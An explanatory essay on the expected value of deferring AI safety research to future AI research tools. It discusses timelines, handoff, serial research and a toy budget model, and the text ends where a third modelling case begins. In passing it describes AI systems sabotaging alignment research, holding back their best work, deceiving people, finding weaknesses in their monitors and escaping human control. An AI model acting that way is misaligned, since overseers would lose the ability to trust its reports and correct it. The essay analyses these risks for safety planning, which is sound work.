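# The expected value of leaving AI safety work to future AI research tools

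## What is being decided when safety work is left to future AI tools?

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, whether through their own actions or through human misuse. Until recently, people did almost all of this research. AI systems can now write the code for an experiment, run it and draft the findings, and they are improving fast enough that a research group can reasonably expect much stronger help within a year or two. Anyone planning safety research therefore has to decide how much to do now and how much to leave until the tools are better. Nobody knows when the tools will be good enough, or whether AI will already be dangerous by then.

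Suppose a foundation officer can pay a small team for one year to work on ways to tell whether an AI model is concealing its aims. The officer can fund that research now, with today's methods, or hold the money until, say, 2028, when it may buy many times as much research because AI does most of the labour. The officer could also fund groundwork, which is present work whose main value is to make later AI tools more productive or safer to use. For example, the team might build tests for scoring AI systems that do research, or collect expert judgements of what good safety research looks like.

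Holding the money is a form of deferral, which means leaving a piece of safety work undone now in order to do it later with AI tools. A research lead who has staff instead of cash faces a harder choice, because researchers' time can't be saved for later. The lead can defer a project only by assigning its staff to something else.

### The basic terms

Much of this research concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026). Alignment is difficult partly because developers do not write a model's goals into it directly. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's behaviour looks right, and no one can afterwards reset those numbers by hand to install a chosen goal, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the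 Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A model is misaligned if it comes out of training with goals its developers did not intend.

An AI research agent is a model that carries out long assignments largely by itself, writing code, running experiments, reading the results and deciding what to try next. Automated alignment research is research on making AI systems safe, done mostly by such agents. Dangerous capabilities are abilities that would let a misaligned or misused AI cause irreversible catastrophe, such as by permanently escaping human control or helping someone design a pathogen.

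Timelines, in this field, means a probability distribution over when AI with dangerous capabilities arrives. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, supplied one point on such a distribution in November. As Patel reported in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow a government could exist within a year. (Superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks.)

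Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. Takeoff could be fast because once AI does the research that improves AI, each improvement yields more and better researchers. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, calls the evidence on the strength of this feedback loop very uncertain. If the loop is strong, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago.

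The decision to defer safety work depends most on the length of the window between AI tools becoming able to do much of the research and AI becoming dangerous. This window can be short even if dangerous AI arrives late. For example, AI could become dangerous in 2040, only a month after useful tools arrive, or in 2029, two years after they arrive.

### Deferral and handoff

Deferral is a decision about when to do the work, while handoff means letting AI systems do and judge the research themselves, with little or no human checking. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who published a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, says handoff begins when humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of the work. By that standard, using an AI as good as the best human experts is not necessarily handoff, because people could still evaluate the results of a fully automated research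 process as they appear and step in when they find a problem.

A person can favour either deferral or handoff and reject the other. A foundation officer who saves money until 2028, then hires a human team that uses AI agents and checks every result, has deferred the work but kept it under human control. A company that lets agents choose, run and grade alignment experiments today is already handing work off. Doubts about an AI's judgement count directly against handoff, but they count against deferral only to the extent that human checkers will be too few or too slow when the deferred work is done.

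That last condition may be hard to meet. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides handoff into the execution of research, the review of it and the decisions about it. Execution is furthest along. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that in September OpenAI's agents were already doing three days' work for each day worked by its human researchers. Decisions are the least advanced, and people still set the broad direction and approve the large steps. But a research process runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so once agents do most of the work, the remaining human steps limit its speed, and removing each one speeds it up more than removing the one before. Deferral does not entail handoff, but a short window pushes people who have deferred towards it, because someone who fully intends to check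 the results later may find, with only a few months available, that checking takes up most of the time.

The term "deferring to AIs" can mislead here, because Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* uses it for what this discussion calls handoff, in which AIs do virtually all the work of developing aligned successors, manage outside risks and make the strategic decisions. The essay argues that if people are in a great rush and cannot buy more time, full handoff to AIs only slightly above the minimum necessary ability is probably the best strategy left. It would still carry huge risks, and more time for safety work beforehand would be highly preferable, so the essay's conditional support for handoff is not a recommendation to leave present work undone.

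### Where the plan comes from

The best-known version of the idea of using AI to align AI comes from two 2022 posts by Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team. The blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem* published "A minimal viable product for alignment" on 29 March and "Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach" on 5 December. In business, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that does its job. Leike applied the term to an AI system just aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors. People would only have to solve enough of the alignment problem to build this system, which would then help with the rest.

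Leike argued for automation because the field had more promising projects than researchers to pursue them. With automation, an organisation could make progress on alignment by spending money on computing power. The AI would not need to outthink the best experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel, and people could then pick the best of a hundred proposals. This assumes that people can recognise a good proposal. Leike told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. The 2022 proposal also included a reply to sceptics: if people cannot judge an alignment proposal even with AI help, they will not be able to adopt the good ones that humans come up with either.

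The answer is incomplete. Carlsmith observes that people who assess a colleague's work usually have some independent reason to think the colleague is honestly trying, and they may lack that reason with an AI. He still defends the general approach, arguing that building an AI that does alignment research at the level of top experts is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build the AI researcher, and would then have its help with the rest. This argument compares difficulty but doesn't account for time. Carlsmith's list of ways to fail includes having such an AI but running out of time, or putting too few resources into its work.

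OpenAI turned the proposal into a programme in July 2023. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on a podcast about AI risk research, describes the plan of the new Superalignment team, which Leike led with Ilya Sutskever. Within four years, the team would work out how to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research at human level and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of its computing power but disbanded it in 2024.

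The plan continued after the team ended. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed as the company's first goal creating an AI that does AI research by itself and working through alignment with its help, while people keep a part in the process by which AI improves itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved in the same direction. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* noted that language models were already contributing to the development of their successors, and asked whether they could give alignment researchers the same kind of help and "help align themselves". In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. It said this trend could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without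 human help. By August, Anthropic was calling automated alignment research increasingly important for letting safety research keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster and former grantmaker now at the evaluation group METR, says every major AI company has the same basic plan. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Cotra called the principle sound, pointing out that when criminals got cars and computers, the police got them too. AI is different because there may be little time to adapt.

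The companies do not claim to have solved alignment. Pachocki concedes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". Patel reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AIs will find the answer while AI capabilities are growing explosively.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long pessimistic about alignment, do not think it is good enough to hope that future AI tools will do the safety work. They think developers are not on track to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives. Their proposed international agreement would halt progress before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. This would give human researchers more time, possibly decades, but they would not have the strongest tools that someone might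 delay safety work to use.

### Whether tools or danger come first

The central worry about deferral is that the skills that make an AI a good safety researcher overlap with those that make it dangerous, so AI may become dangerous at about the same time as it becomes good at safety research. A good safety researcher can design an experiment on a model, write the training code, interpret the result and find weaknesses in a monitoring system. An AI with the same skills can improve the next AI and find weaknesses in the system that monitors it.

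Leike acknowledged in 2022 that most of the hours in empirical alignment research go on the same activities as ordinary machine-learning research, so by the time an AI contributes significantly to alignment, the automation of AI research in general will probably have begun. OpenAI prioritises both. Pachocki writes that the company could make its models better at mathematics but does not prioritise it, "because of the urgency we feel about RSI and automated alignment research" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). In *An Alien Mind* (2026), a response to Pachocki's essay, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz remarks that RSI and automated alignment research look like very similar points on the tech tree, the branching order in which technologies make others possible.

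An alignment research assistant does not need the open internet or any means of acting in the world, so a company can withhold both even where it cannot separate the abilities useful for safety research from the dangerous ones. This protection weakens as AI takes over more of the research, because an agent that directs its own research needs computing power and access to training runs, and a misaligned agent would need the same resources to shape its successors.

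Suppose first that capable tools arrive well before danger. For example, agents can do most safety research by 2028, and neither they nor their successors pose a catastrophic risk until 2032. The foundation officer who saved then has four years to buy research at the lower price, which is enough time for even slow experiments to finish.

If AI research tools arrive at the same time as dangerous AI, the time available to use them for safety work shrinks to months or weeks. Cotra thinks the period between AI automating AI research and uncontrollable superintelligence could be a year or less. Agents can still produce a great deal in that time, but extra agents do little to speed up research whose steps must be done in order. How much of the deferred work gets done therefore depends on how much of it is sequential.

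Dangerous AI may also arrive before the research tools do, in which case deferred work would get no help in time and only research already finished would count. Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt this order when the danger is loss of control. An AI capable of taking over would probably also be capable of top-level alignment research, not least because it would eventually have to align its own successors. So someone would have had the tools for at least some period before the disaster. That period could be very short, however, and an AI able to do the research may sabotage it or hold back its best work. The argument also does not apply to misuse, since a model could help make a weapon while being a mediocre alignment researcher. Pachocki notes that AI can become very dangerous by surpassing enough human abilities, without matching all of them.

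The ordering may also differ between kinds of safety work. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates running alignment experiments from conceptual research, which asks what to aim for and how to measure it, and from direct work on making particular systems more aligned. Experiments are the most obvious fit for the abilities AI is now gaining. For purposes of automation, designing good tests counts as conceptual research. So even if an officer is right to expect a comfortable window for experiments, there may not be one for the concepts behind them.

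### What the answer turns on

The officer's choice depends on five quantities. One is the in-time probability, *q*, which is the chance that the window is long enough to finish the deferred work. It depends on beliefs about timelines and takeoff speed and on the length of the project, so a two-week experiment and a five-year research programme have different values of *q* in the same world.

The research multiplier, *m*, is how many times as much research a unit of effort produces with the later tools as it does today. If *m* is 20, a year's budget held until the tools arrive funds as much research as twenty years' budget would today, provided enough time remains to use it.

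Much of the later research will depend on decisions that the officer does not control, above all the share of AI labour that goes to safety. A company can use its agents during the window to align the next model or to make it more capable, and by Cotra's account no company had given a figure for the split. AI-written results will also be of little use, however many there are, if reviewers cannot tell which are sound, and they could do harm if developers relied on them.

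The remaining quantity is the value that present work adds and later work could not. A test that the team finishes this year can raise *m* for every group that uses it afterwards. But if agents could reproduce a finding in an afternoon in 2028, the only benefit of producing it now is having it two years sooner.

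## What is gained and what is lost by waiting?

People who study catastrophic risks debated when to do that research long before AI could do any of it. In July 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked how the value of a unit of work depends on when someone does it. (An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.) Ord was thinking in decades, but his reasons for working early and for working late still apply to a two-year plan, though their relative weights change.

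### The case for waiting

Ord's reason for working late is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see how likely it is and what would help. He imagines a researcher who spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may learn afterwards that AI was not the most urgent risk, or that she had picked the wrong part of the problem. Mainstream AI researchers might have done the same work anyway, or work on regulation might have achieved more. She couldn't have known this when she started, but starting later would have left less to luck. Later researchers may also have tools that make the same work easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that, for all these reasons, specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

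That figure is a judgement, not a calculation, and it depends on how far off the danger is. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, which put most of the risk 25 years or more away. The foundation officer choosing between 2026 and 2028 is looking only two years ahead. A team that tests today's models for hidden aims is studying models similar to the ones it worries about, so it is much less likely to have picked the wrong problem. But better tools are a stronger reason to wait than they were in 2014, because they now improve within months.

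Mathematics shows how much difference tools can make. In autumn 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a five-year project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem by rewriting its proof so that a program called Lean can check every step. *Formalizing Fermat* (Buzzard, 2025) describes the project's progress after eight months. The project had a £1 million grant, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* (2026). Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete formal proof in 11 days in August 2026. The Next Web estimated that the agents' output would cost about $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model. A funder in 2024 who wanted only a checked proof would have got it sooner, and perhaps more cheaply, by waiting until August 2026 to spend the money.

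Safety research may not speed up as much. Lean could check whether each proof was valid, but no program can do that for a claim about a model's aims. The agents also built on extensive human work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* (2026) credits Mathlib, mathematicians' shared library of formal proofs, and 106 files the agents adapted from Buzzard's project and a related one. If every earlier funder had waited for better tools, the agents would have had none of this work to use. Still, AI agents have begun to do well in safety research where the target is clear. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), their best fixes for known failures beat one-shot ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

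Waiting could also make far more labour available. A developer that has just trained a large model can use the same computers to run many copies of it. In 2023 Lukas Finnveden, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much alignment research those copies could do. Finnveden imagined a cautious group of developers months ahead of its rivals. The group stops advancing when going further would carry a significant risk of AI takeover, and its AIs then work only on alignment until the rivals catch up.

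Finnveden's estimate starts from a model trained for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023. Those chips could run enough copies of the model to produce about 20 million tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word). Finnveden assumed that 100 tokens would advance alignment as much as one second of a human researcher's time, so the copies would match about 200,000 people working at once. Because AIs work faster than people and don't sleep, Finnveden equated each month of the group's lead with 15,000 researchers working for 15 months. A model trained with a thousand times as much computation, over four months, would raise the number of researchers to 1.5 million.

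Finnveden gave several caveats. He more or less invented the exchange rate of 100 tokens per second of research. If the method needs people to supervise the AIs, the supervisors may be too few or too slow to keep up. If thieves copied the model, the group would lose its lead at once. An AI's abilities will also differ from a person's, so it may do some parts of the research very well and others badly. The most important caveat for deferral is that the amount of work the group could safely automate depends on how well it has prepared, so Finnveden would want people to do a lot of alignment research in advance.

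The early supply of AI labour now looks smaller than it once did. Models do better on hard problems when they use more computation on each one, so the first AIs to match top experts may be expensive to run. Earlier estimates ran to tens of millions of human equivalents or more. (Finnveden's chips would supply about 23 million if one token were worth a second of human thought.) In *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives an example that comes to 20,000. He supposes that a leading developer has $15 million worth of computing power per hour, that a human expert costs $300 an hour, and that an AI doing the same work at first costs ten times as much. He also allows for the longer hours that AIs work. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also warns that developers may be able to run fewer copies of each new model,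 and that the first human-level systems may cost more.

The shortage might not last. Greenblatt thinks costs could fall sharply within three months or less as AI speeds up AI research. But a developer that can afford to run millions of expert-level AIs can also run some substantially superhuman ones. So the abundant cheap labour that makes waiting attractive may arrive only after AI has passed the point where Finnveden's cautious group would have stopped.

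### Why some work is worth more when done early

Ord thought some kinds of work were better done early. Correcting the direction of an effort, which he calls course setting, is worth more the sooner it happens, because less effort then goes the wrong way. Self-improvement, meaning any lasting gain in the abilities of a person or organisation, pays off for longer if it comes early. The same is true of growth, in which present labour produces more labour later. He thought an hour spent early on recruiting people to a cause could well yield a hundred hours of later work. Labour spent on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much now as later.

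These reasons favour general-purpose resources over specific findings. Money, trained people and political influence don't suffer much from nearsightedness, because they can be redirected to whatever turns out to matter. If the officer trains ten researchers in 2026, they can work on any problem that looks urgent in 2028, when a study of one 2026 model may be out of date. Ord therefore wanted the decade after 2014 to go more to course setting, self-improvement and growth, with direct research on particular risks coming later. That decade is over, so even on his schedule it is now time for more direct research.

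Ord also allowed for some early direct research when it helps the general effort. Such research might show whether a risk is credible or which part of it to study, or make a field respectable enough to attract many more academics. For example, the officer's team might discover within a year that models conceal their aims in one kind of task and rarely in others. AI agents might discover this much faster in 2028, but if the team waited for them, other groups would spend two years studying the wrong tasks.

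Growth and self-improvement are weaker reasons for early work when the horizon is short. Savings that earn a few per cent a year gain little by 2028, and a doctoral student who starts now will not finish by then. If AI agents soon do most of the research, there is also less reason to train people to do it, though people who can judge the agents' work will still be valuable. Course setting remains a stronger reason for early work, since a change of direction can bring benefits within weeks.

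Ord's remaining reason for early work is serial depth, which exists when each stage of a job must finish before the next can start. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many builders there are. Ord said he was least certain of this factor. He wrote that no one should save all research labour for the last possible year, but that it was unclear how many years ahead the work had to begin. The business examples he knew of suggested a couple of years at most, and starting early brought the risk of working on the wrong problem.

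When dangerous AI was thirty years away, a two-year sequence of steps gave nobody much reason to hurry. The sequence matters far more to an officer who waits until 2028 for better tools and then finds that AI will be dangerous within a year. Even by Ord's modest estimate of serial depth, the steps would then take too long, unless the new tools shorten them.

### The disadvantages of working late

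In *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues against relying on late work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, can do roughly the full range of human mental work. By "endgame safety" Byrnes means safety work left until just before people run AGI that could slip irreversibly out of control, or even until after they have started. Some work has to happen then, since nobody can check a program for bugs before someone writes it. Researchers at that stage will also know more about how AGI works and may have early versions to test. Byrnes objects to using that future knowledge as a reason to move effort away from present research and into the last stage.

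Researchers who start late will be in a hurry, Byrnes argues, because if they don't deploy their AGI soon, someone less careful probably will. Hiring ten times as many people would not let them finish ten times sooner, because new concepts can take years to form and more years to spread. Byrnes thinks evolution and plate tectonics won acceptance partly because their stubborn opponents eventually died. Complex tools also take time to design, build, test and repair. Rapid hiring brings in people who know less and need training, so doing safety research now is valuable partly because it prepares people to help later.

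Finding a problem late can be almost as bad as missing it. Researchers may have an early AGI that reliably deceives people and still not know how to stop it. They may apply a fix that only makes the system better at not getting caught. Or they may conclude that their whole approach to AGI is wrong when they have no time left to start again. Byrnes points out that an early hint could steer developers towards a safer design while they can still choose one. Once one design is close to working, no other is likely to catch up. More AI labour would help little here, because developers would still have to give up a nearly finished system while their competitors carried on.

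Byrnes also rejects hurrying towards AGI so that more productive research can start sooner. He compares this to putting every alignment researcher into hibernation for some years and then waking them up, which is strictly worse than letting them work in the meantime. One commenter countered that three companies had the best models in 2023 and one of them, Anthropic, focused mostly on safety, so perhaps a third of automated research would go to alignment if automation began at once. If five more companies had reached the frontier two years later, none of them much concerned with safety, the share might fall to an eighth. The commenter admitted that this rests on many assumptions, including that early AIs could do useful alignment research. The share of AI labour going to safety could also fall while someone waits who is only deferring work, not hurrying AGI.

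In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute illustrates the problem of time with a numerical example. Suppose that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people work on in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If something brings AGI forward by two years, the project fails, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of parallel research.

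Soares aimed this example at researchers who speed up AI in order to learn about alignment, but it also applies to deferral. With 26 years to go, a planner could leave the parallel pieces for two decades but the serial ones for only a year. Soares thinks that studying how existing models behave is mostly parallel work, because many people can observe them at once, while developing the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly serial. He compares the serial work to the work behind general relativity, and suspects that a field sometimes needs a new generation, brought up on half-right ideas, before anyone sees the problem properly.

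One reader objected that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, while engineering can go much faster with more people, as it does in wartime. Another answered that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem. A further reply was that people may not need a complete theory. As with Leike's minimal viable product, rough practical methods that work for AI of about human ability might be enough if takeoff is slow enough for that AI to help improve them before anyone builds something stronger.

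The value of waiting depends mainly on how much of alignment research must be done in sequence, which nobody has measured. Soares chose 25 years of serial work as an illustration, while Ord's business examples suggest two years. A planner also can't be sure in advance which projects are serial and which can be done in parallel, because an experiment that looks parallel may reveal the concept that everything else depends on.

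### What fast AI researchers would speed up

Byrnes and Soares were mainly describing human researchers short of time, and AI researchers would remove some of the difficulties. A developer doesn't have to recruit or train each copy of a model, so the shortage of skilled people would matter only for the work that humans still do, such as checking results. AIs may also complete a sequence of steps faster than people, as well as do more work in parallel. At the speed Finnveden assumed, 15 months of work in each calendar month, an AI would take 20 months to finish a chain of reasoning that would take a person 25 years.

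This assumes that AI can do the conceptual steps. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay suggested that some pessimists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect AI to be good at running many experiments but bad at the deep, serial thinking they believe alignment needs. AI's record in mathematics is now evidence against the broader claim that AI is bad at such thinking in general. For example, Anthropic notes that AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis produced new mathematics. But mathematicians usually know what would count as a proof, while alignment researchers still disagree about what to aim for and how they would recognise it.

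AI can also build tools quickly, though people still have to find out which tools it needs. The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem made early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic reports that the effort succeeded after the team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of what the agents have proved and what remains. A Columbia University research group and its collaborators had designed the platform. The agents could perhaps have built something similar, but a team that discovers such a need in the last months before danger would have less time to recover from the first failure.

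Some experiments take a long time however fast the researcher works. A study that requires training a large model takes at least as long as the training. A study of whether a model's behaviour changes over six months of use takes at least six months, even with a faster analyst. More agents can't shorten the wait, though they can run other experiments in the meantime if they have enough computing power.

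Human agreement is harder to speed up. The Next Web reports that Lean has checked the whole Fermat proof, but none of its 13 million lines can currently enter the Mathlib library. Mathlib does not accept reviews by AI, its human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written code, and about 3,000 proposed changes are already open. This delay occurred even though a program can settle whether a proof is correct. A safety finding might require a company to abandon a valuable model based on evidence its leaders can't check themselves, and they may well take longer to accept it.

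Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, discusses which challenges people can leave to aligned superintelligence. The search for new drugs is a good candidate, since the results of searching by hand matter only until AI can search much faster. Treaties and new institutions are poor candidates, because countries can take years to negotiate them and superintelligence might not speed up negotiations much. Political leaders also serve terms of several years, so those in office when superintelligence arrives may have been elected well before it. If they still make the important decisions, they will need background knowledge that they may not have time to acquire once change is under way.

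Some opportunities disappear during the wait. Forethought gives the example of a deal in which the United States and China each promise to respect and share with the other if they win the race to superintelligence. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to sign, so a funder who waits for AI to draft a better agreement could get the draft too late. Countries are also setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may still apply when AI is far more powerful.

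Forethought adds that collecting good data on a problem now, or breaking it into well-defined questions, may let AI start working on it a few months sooner. During a fast takeoff, AI could do a great deal of research in those months, when people most need it.

### Applying the same discount to alignment research

The argument that AI will soon do the work better is often used selectively. Anthony DiGiovanni, who works on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale), objects to this in *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*. DiGiovanni often hears that s-risk research makes less difference than alignment research, because people can delegate it to aligned AI if alignment goes well, and they have little hope of shaping the future if it doesn't. But OpenAI's main plan, and part of Anthropic's, is to delegate alignment research to AI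 too. Anyone who discounts s-risk research because AI will do it should therefore also discount present alignment research.

DiGiovanni supports the comparison with two claims that seem fairly common among alignment researchers. The first is that aligning models on tasks people can judge is not very hard, and that companies will do it anyway to make their models useful. The second is that models that only make predictions, without pursuing goals of their own, could help align AI on harder tasks with little risk of takeover. If both are right, AI will make a lot of today's alignment research obsolete. At least one reader replied that they already discount alignment research in this way.

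People still have reasons to do some of the work themselves. They need practice to recognise good alignment research, and their examples can help train the AIs that will do more of it. Early attempts also show how hard the problem is, which helps people judge whether the world should avoid deploying certain kinds of AI. And if each generation of AI helps to align the next, a mistake in what people give the first generation could carry through to all the later ones. DiGiovanni thinks these reasons also apply to s-risk research. He grants that alignment research is probably still more likely to make a difference, but thinks people overstate the gap.

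One can consistently discount some projects more than others. Forethought considers the sceptical argument that superintelligence will either be misaligned and take over, or be aligned and able to solve everything else, so people need to prepare only for alignment. On this argument, alignment is special because it has to come first. But the companies plan to use more limited AIs for much of the alignment research before superintelligence exists. DiGiovanni's point is strongest for work that these AIs could do safely. It does not apply to the work needed to make the first of them trustworthy, because people can't leave that work to AIs they don't yet know they can trust.

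*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) uses this point to argue against full automation. If people hand all alignment research to AI, their last alignment work is building the AI that takes over the research. The author doubts that they can do this well without a good understanding of what might go wrong. This is less of a problem for deferral with human checking, because people can still correct the AIs later, but they need some way to tell when correction is necessary. The foundation officer's project on concealed aims is partly meant to develop tests for this. AI agents in 2028 could probably develop such tests much faster than the team can now, but the officer would need at least one working test before deciding whether to believe those agents' reports.

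## How can the expected value of waiting be calculated?

A small model can combine the chance of finishing in time (*q*) with the productivity of later tools (*m*). This one is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. It has two periods, now and later, and a budget of 1. The foundation officer spends a share *x* of the budget now, when each unit of money buys one unit of research, and holds the rest. With probability *q*, the tools arrive early enough to be useful, and each unit of held money buys *m* units of research. Otherwise, danger comes first and the held money buys nothing.

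The officer therefore ends up with *x* + *m*(1 − *x*) units of research if the tools come in time and only *x* if they don't. How much the officer should hold depends on what those amounts are worth.

### Case 1: value proportional to research

Suppose that twice as much research is always worth twice as much. Then the officer should maximise the expected amount:

expected research = *x* + *qm*(1 − *x*)

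Spending a unit of money now instead of later gains 1 and loses *qm*. The officer should therefore hold everything if *qm* is greater than 1 and spend everything now if it is less than 1. Splitting the budget is never better than the best of these two options.

With *q* = 0.7 and *m* = 10, holding the whole budget yields 7 units on average and spending it now yields 1. With *m* still at 10, holding has the higher expected value whenever *q* is above 0.1. An officer who put *q* at 0.15 would therefore hold the whole budget, despite an 85% chance of ending up with no research.

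The simplest argument for deferral uses this arithmetic, which is right for some decisions. If there are hundreds of similar problems and solving each removes the same amount of risk, the hundredth solution is worth as much as the first. But safety research probably has diminishing returns. The first good test for concealed aims may catch the most common kind of deception, while the tenth catches a few cases the other nine missed. If so, having no research when danger arrives is much worse than having a little.

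### Case 2: diminishing returns

A standard way to represent diminishing returns is to let value grow with the logarithm of total research. Every doubling then adds the same amount, so going from 1 unit to 2 is worth as much as going from 10 to 20. The officer now maximises:

*q* ln(*x* + *m*(1 − *x*)) + (1 − *q*) ln(*x*)

Moving a little money from later to now gains (1 − *q*)/*x* per unit in the world where danger comes first. In the world where the tools come in time, it loses *q*(*m* − 1)/(*x* + *m*(1 − *x*)). At the best split these are equal, which gives:

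best *x* = (1 − *q*)*m*/(*m* − 1)

With *q* = 0.7 and *m* = 10, the officer should spend 0.33 of the budget now. Raising *m* to 100 lowers that share only to 0.30. However good the tools become, the share never falls below 1 − *q*, the chance that they come too late. Because the calculation uses a logarithm, a tenfold improvement in the tools adds about the same value to the good outcome whether the officer has saved half the budget or all of it, so it barely affects the split.

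The best share to spend now is as follows for other values.

| | *m* = 2 | *m* = 10 | *m* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| *q* = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| *q* = 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| *q* = 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The condition for holding anything is still that *qm* exceeds 1, as in Case 1. Diminishing returns change how much to hold once that condition is met. They also mean that once *m* is about 10, two people who disagree about whether it is 10 or 100 should still divide the budget in nearly the same way, while a disagreement over *q* matters a great deal.

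Gamblers know this formula as the Kelly rule. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who gets the results of baseball games over a private but error-prone wire before the betting closes. Betting everything each time maximises the gambler's expected wealth but leads to certain ruin if the betting goes on long enough. If the wire is right 70% of the time and bets pay even money, the gambler should bet 40% of the capital and keep 60%. The 60% kept matches the table's entry for *q* = 0.7 and *m* = 2, which is the share of money to spend now. Kelly's general formula for the unbet share gives the other entries too. In one version, where the track takes no cut and the gambler can bet on every outcome, the gambler "ignores the posted odds" and bets according to the probabilities alone.

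The logarithm in Kelly's betting problem comes from reinvestment, which multiplies the same capital over and over. Kelly points out that a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings should simply maximise his expected winnings on every bet, as in Case 1. Dangerous AI arrives once, and nobody reinvests the proceeds, so Kelly's argument gives the officer no reason to use a logarithm. The reason has to come from the way research reduces risk, as it does in Case 3.

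### Research that already exists

The formula in Case 2 assumes that the officer starts from nothing, which makes spending nothing now look infinitely bad. But there is already some safety research. Call the existing stock *R*0, measured in units of the new budget, and add it to the total in both worlds. The best share becomes:

best *x* = ((1 − *q*)*m* − *R*0(*qm* − 1))/(*m* − 1)

With *q* = 0.7 and *m* = 10, the share to spend now falls from 0.33 to 0.20 if *R*0 is 0.2, and to nothing if *R*0 is 0.5, because past work already provides a hedge if danger comes before the tools. An *R*0 of 0.5 means that the new budget is twice as large as all the useful work so far, so on these numbers only a budget larger than that would justify spending some of it now as a hedge.

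The value of *R*0 depends heavily on how much past work counts as "useful". *How hard a problem is alignment*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates that between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years of work have gone into AI safety since 2001, with a middle value of about 10,000. The figures come from rough estimates by AI models, which disagreed with one another. If most of that work still applies to the systems that will be dangerous, *R*0 is large for almost any funder. Someone who thinks the field has mostly explored dead ends should use a much smaller figure, and so should spend more now, provided the new money goes to something better.

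A single funder also has to consider what everyone else will do. The officer's budget is too small to change the field's totals much, so the officer should compare how much good one more unit would do now and later. With logarithmic value, the officer should hold the money as long as the field will have less than *q*(*m* − 1)/(1 − *q*) times as much research if the tools come in time as if they don't. For *q* = 0.7 and *m* = 10, this threshold is 21. Above it, the late period is already so well supplied that the officer should spend now.

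The ratio could easily be above 21, because AI companies will own most of the later research labour and some of them plan to use it on alignment. Finnveden's larger estimate is almost 1.9 million person-years for each month of a developer's lead, nearly 190 times the middle estimate of all work so far. Finnveden's caveats still apply, but a funder who expects a lot of free AI labour later has a reason to pay for research now, even if each dollar would buy ten times as much research by then.

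### Case 3: a threshold

Alignment may need a fixed amount of research, *D*, to succeed, and anything less may be worthless, like an unfinished bridge. An earlier model of spending on AI safety, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, makes the same all-or-nothing assumption.

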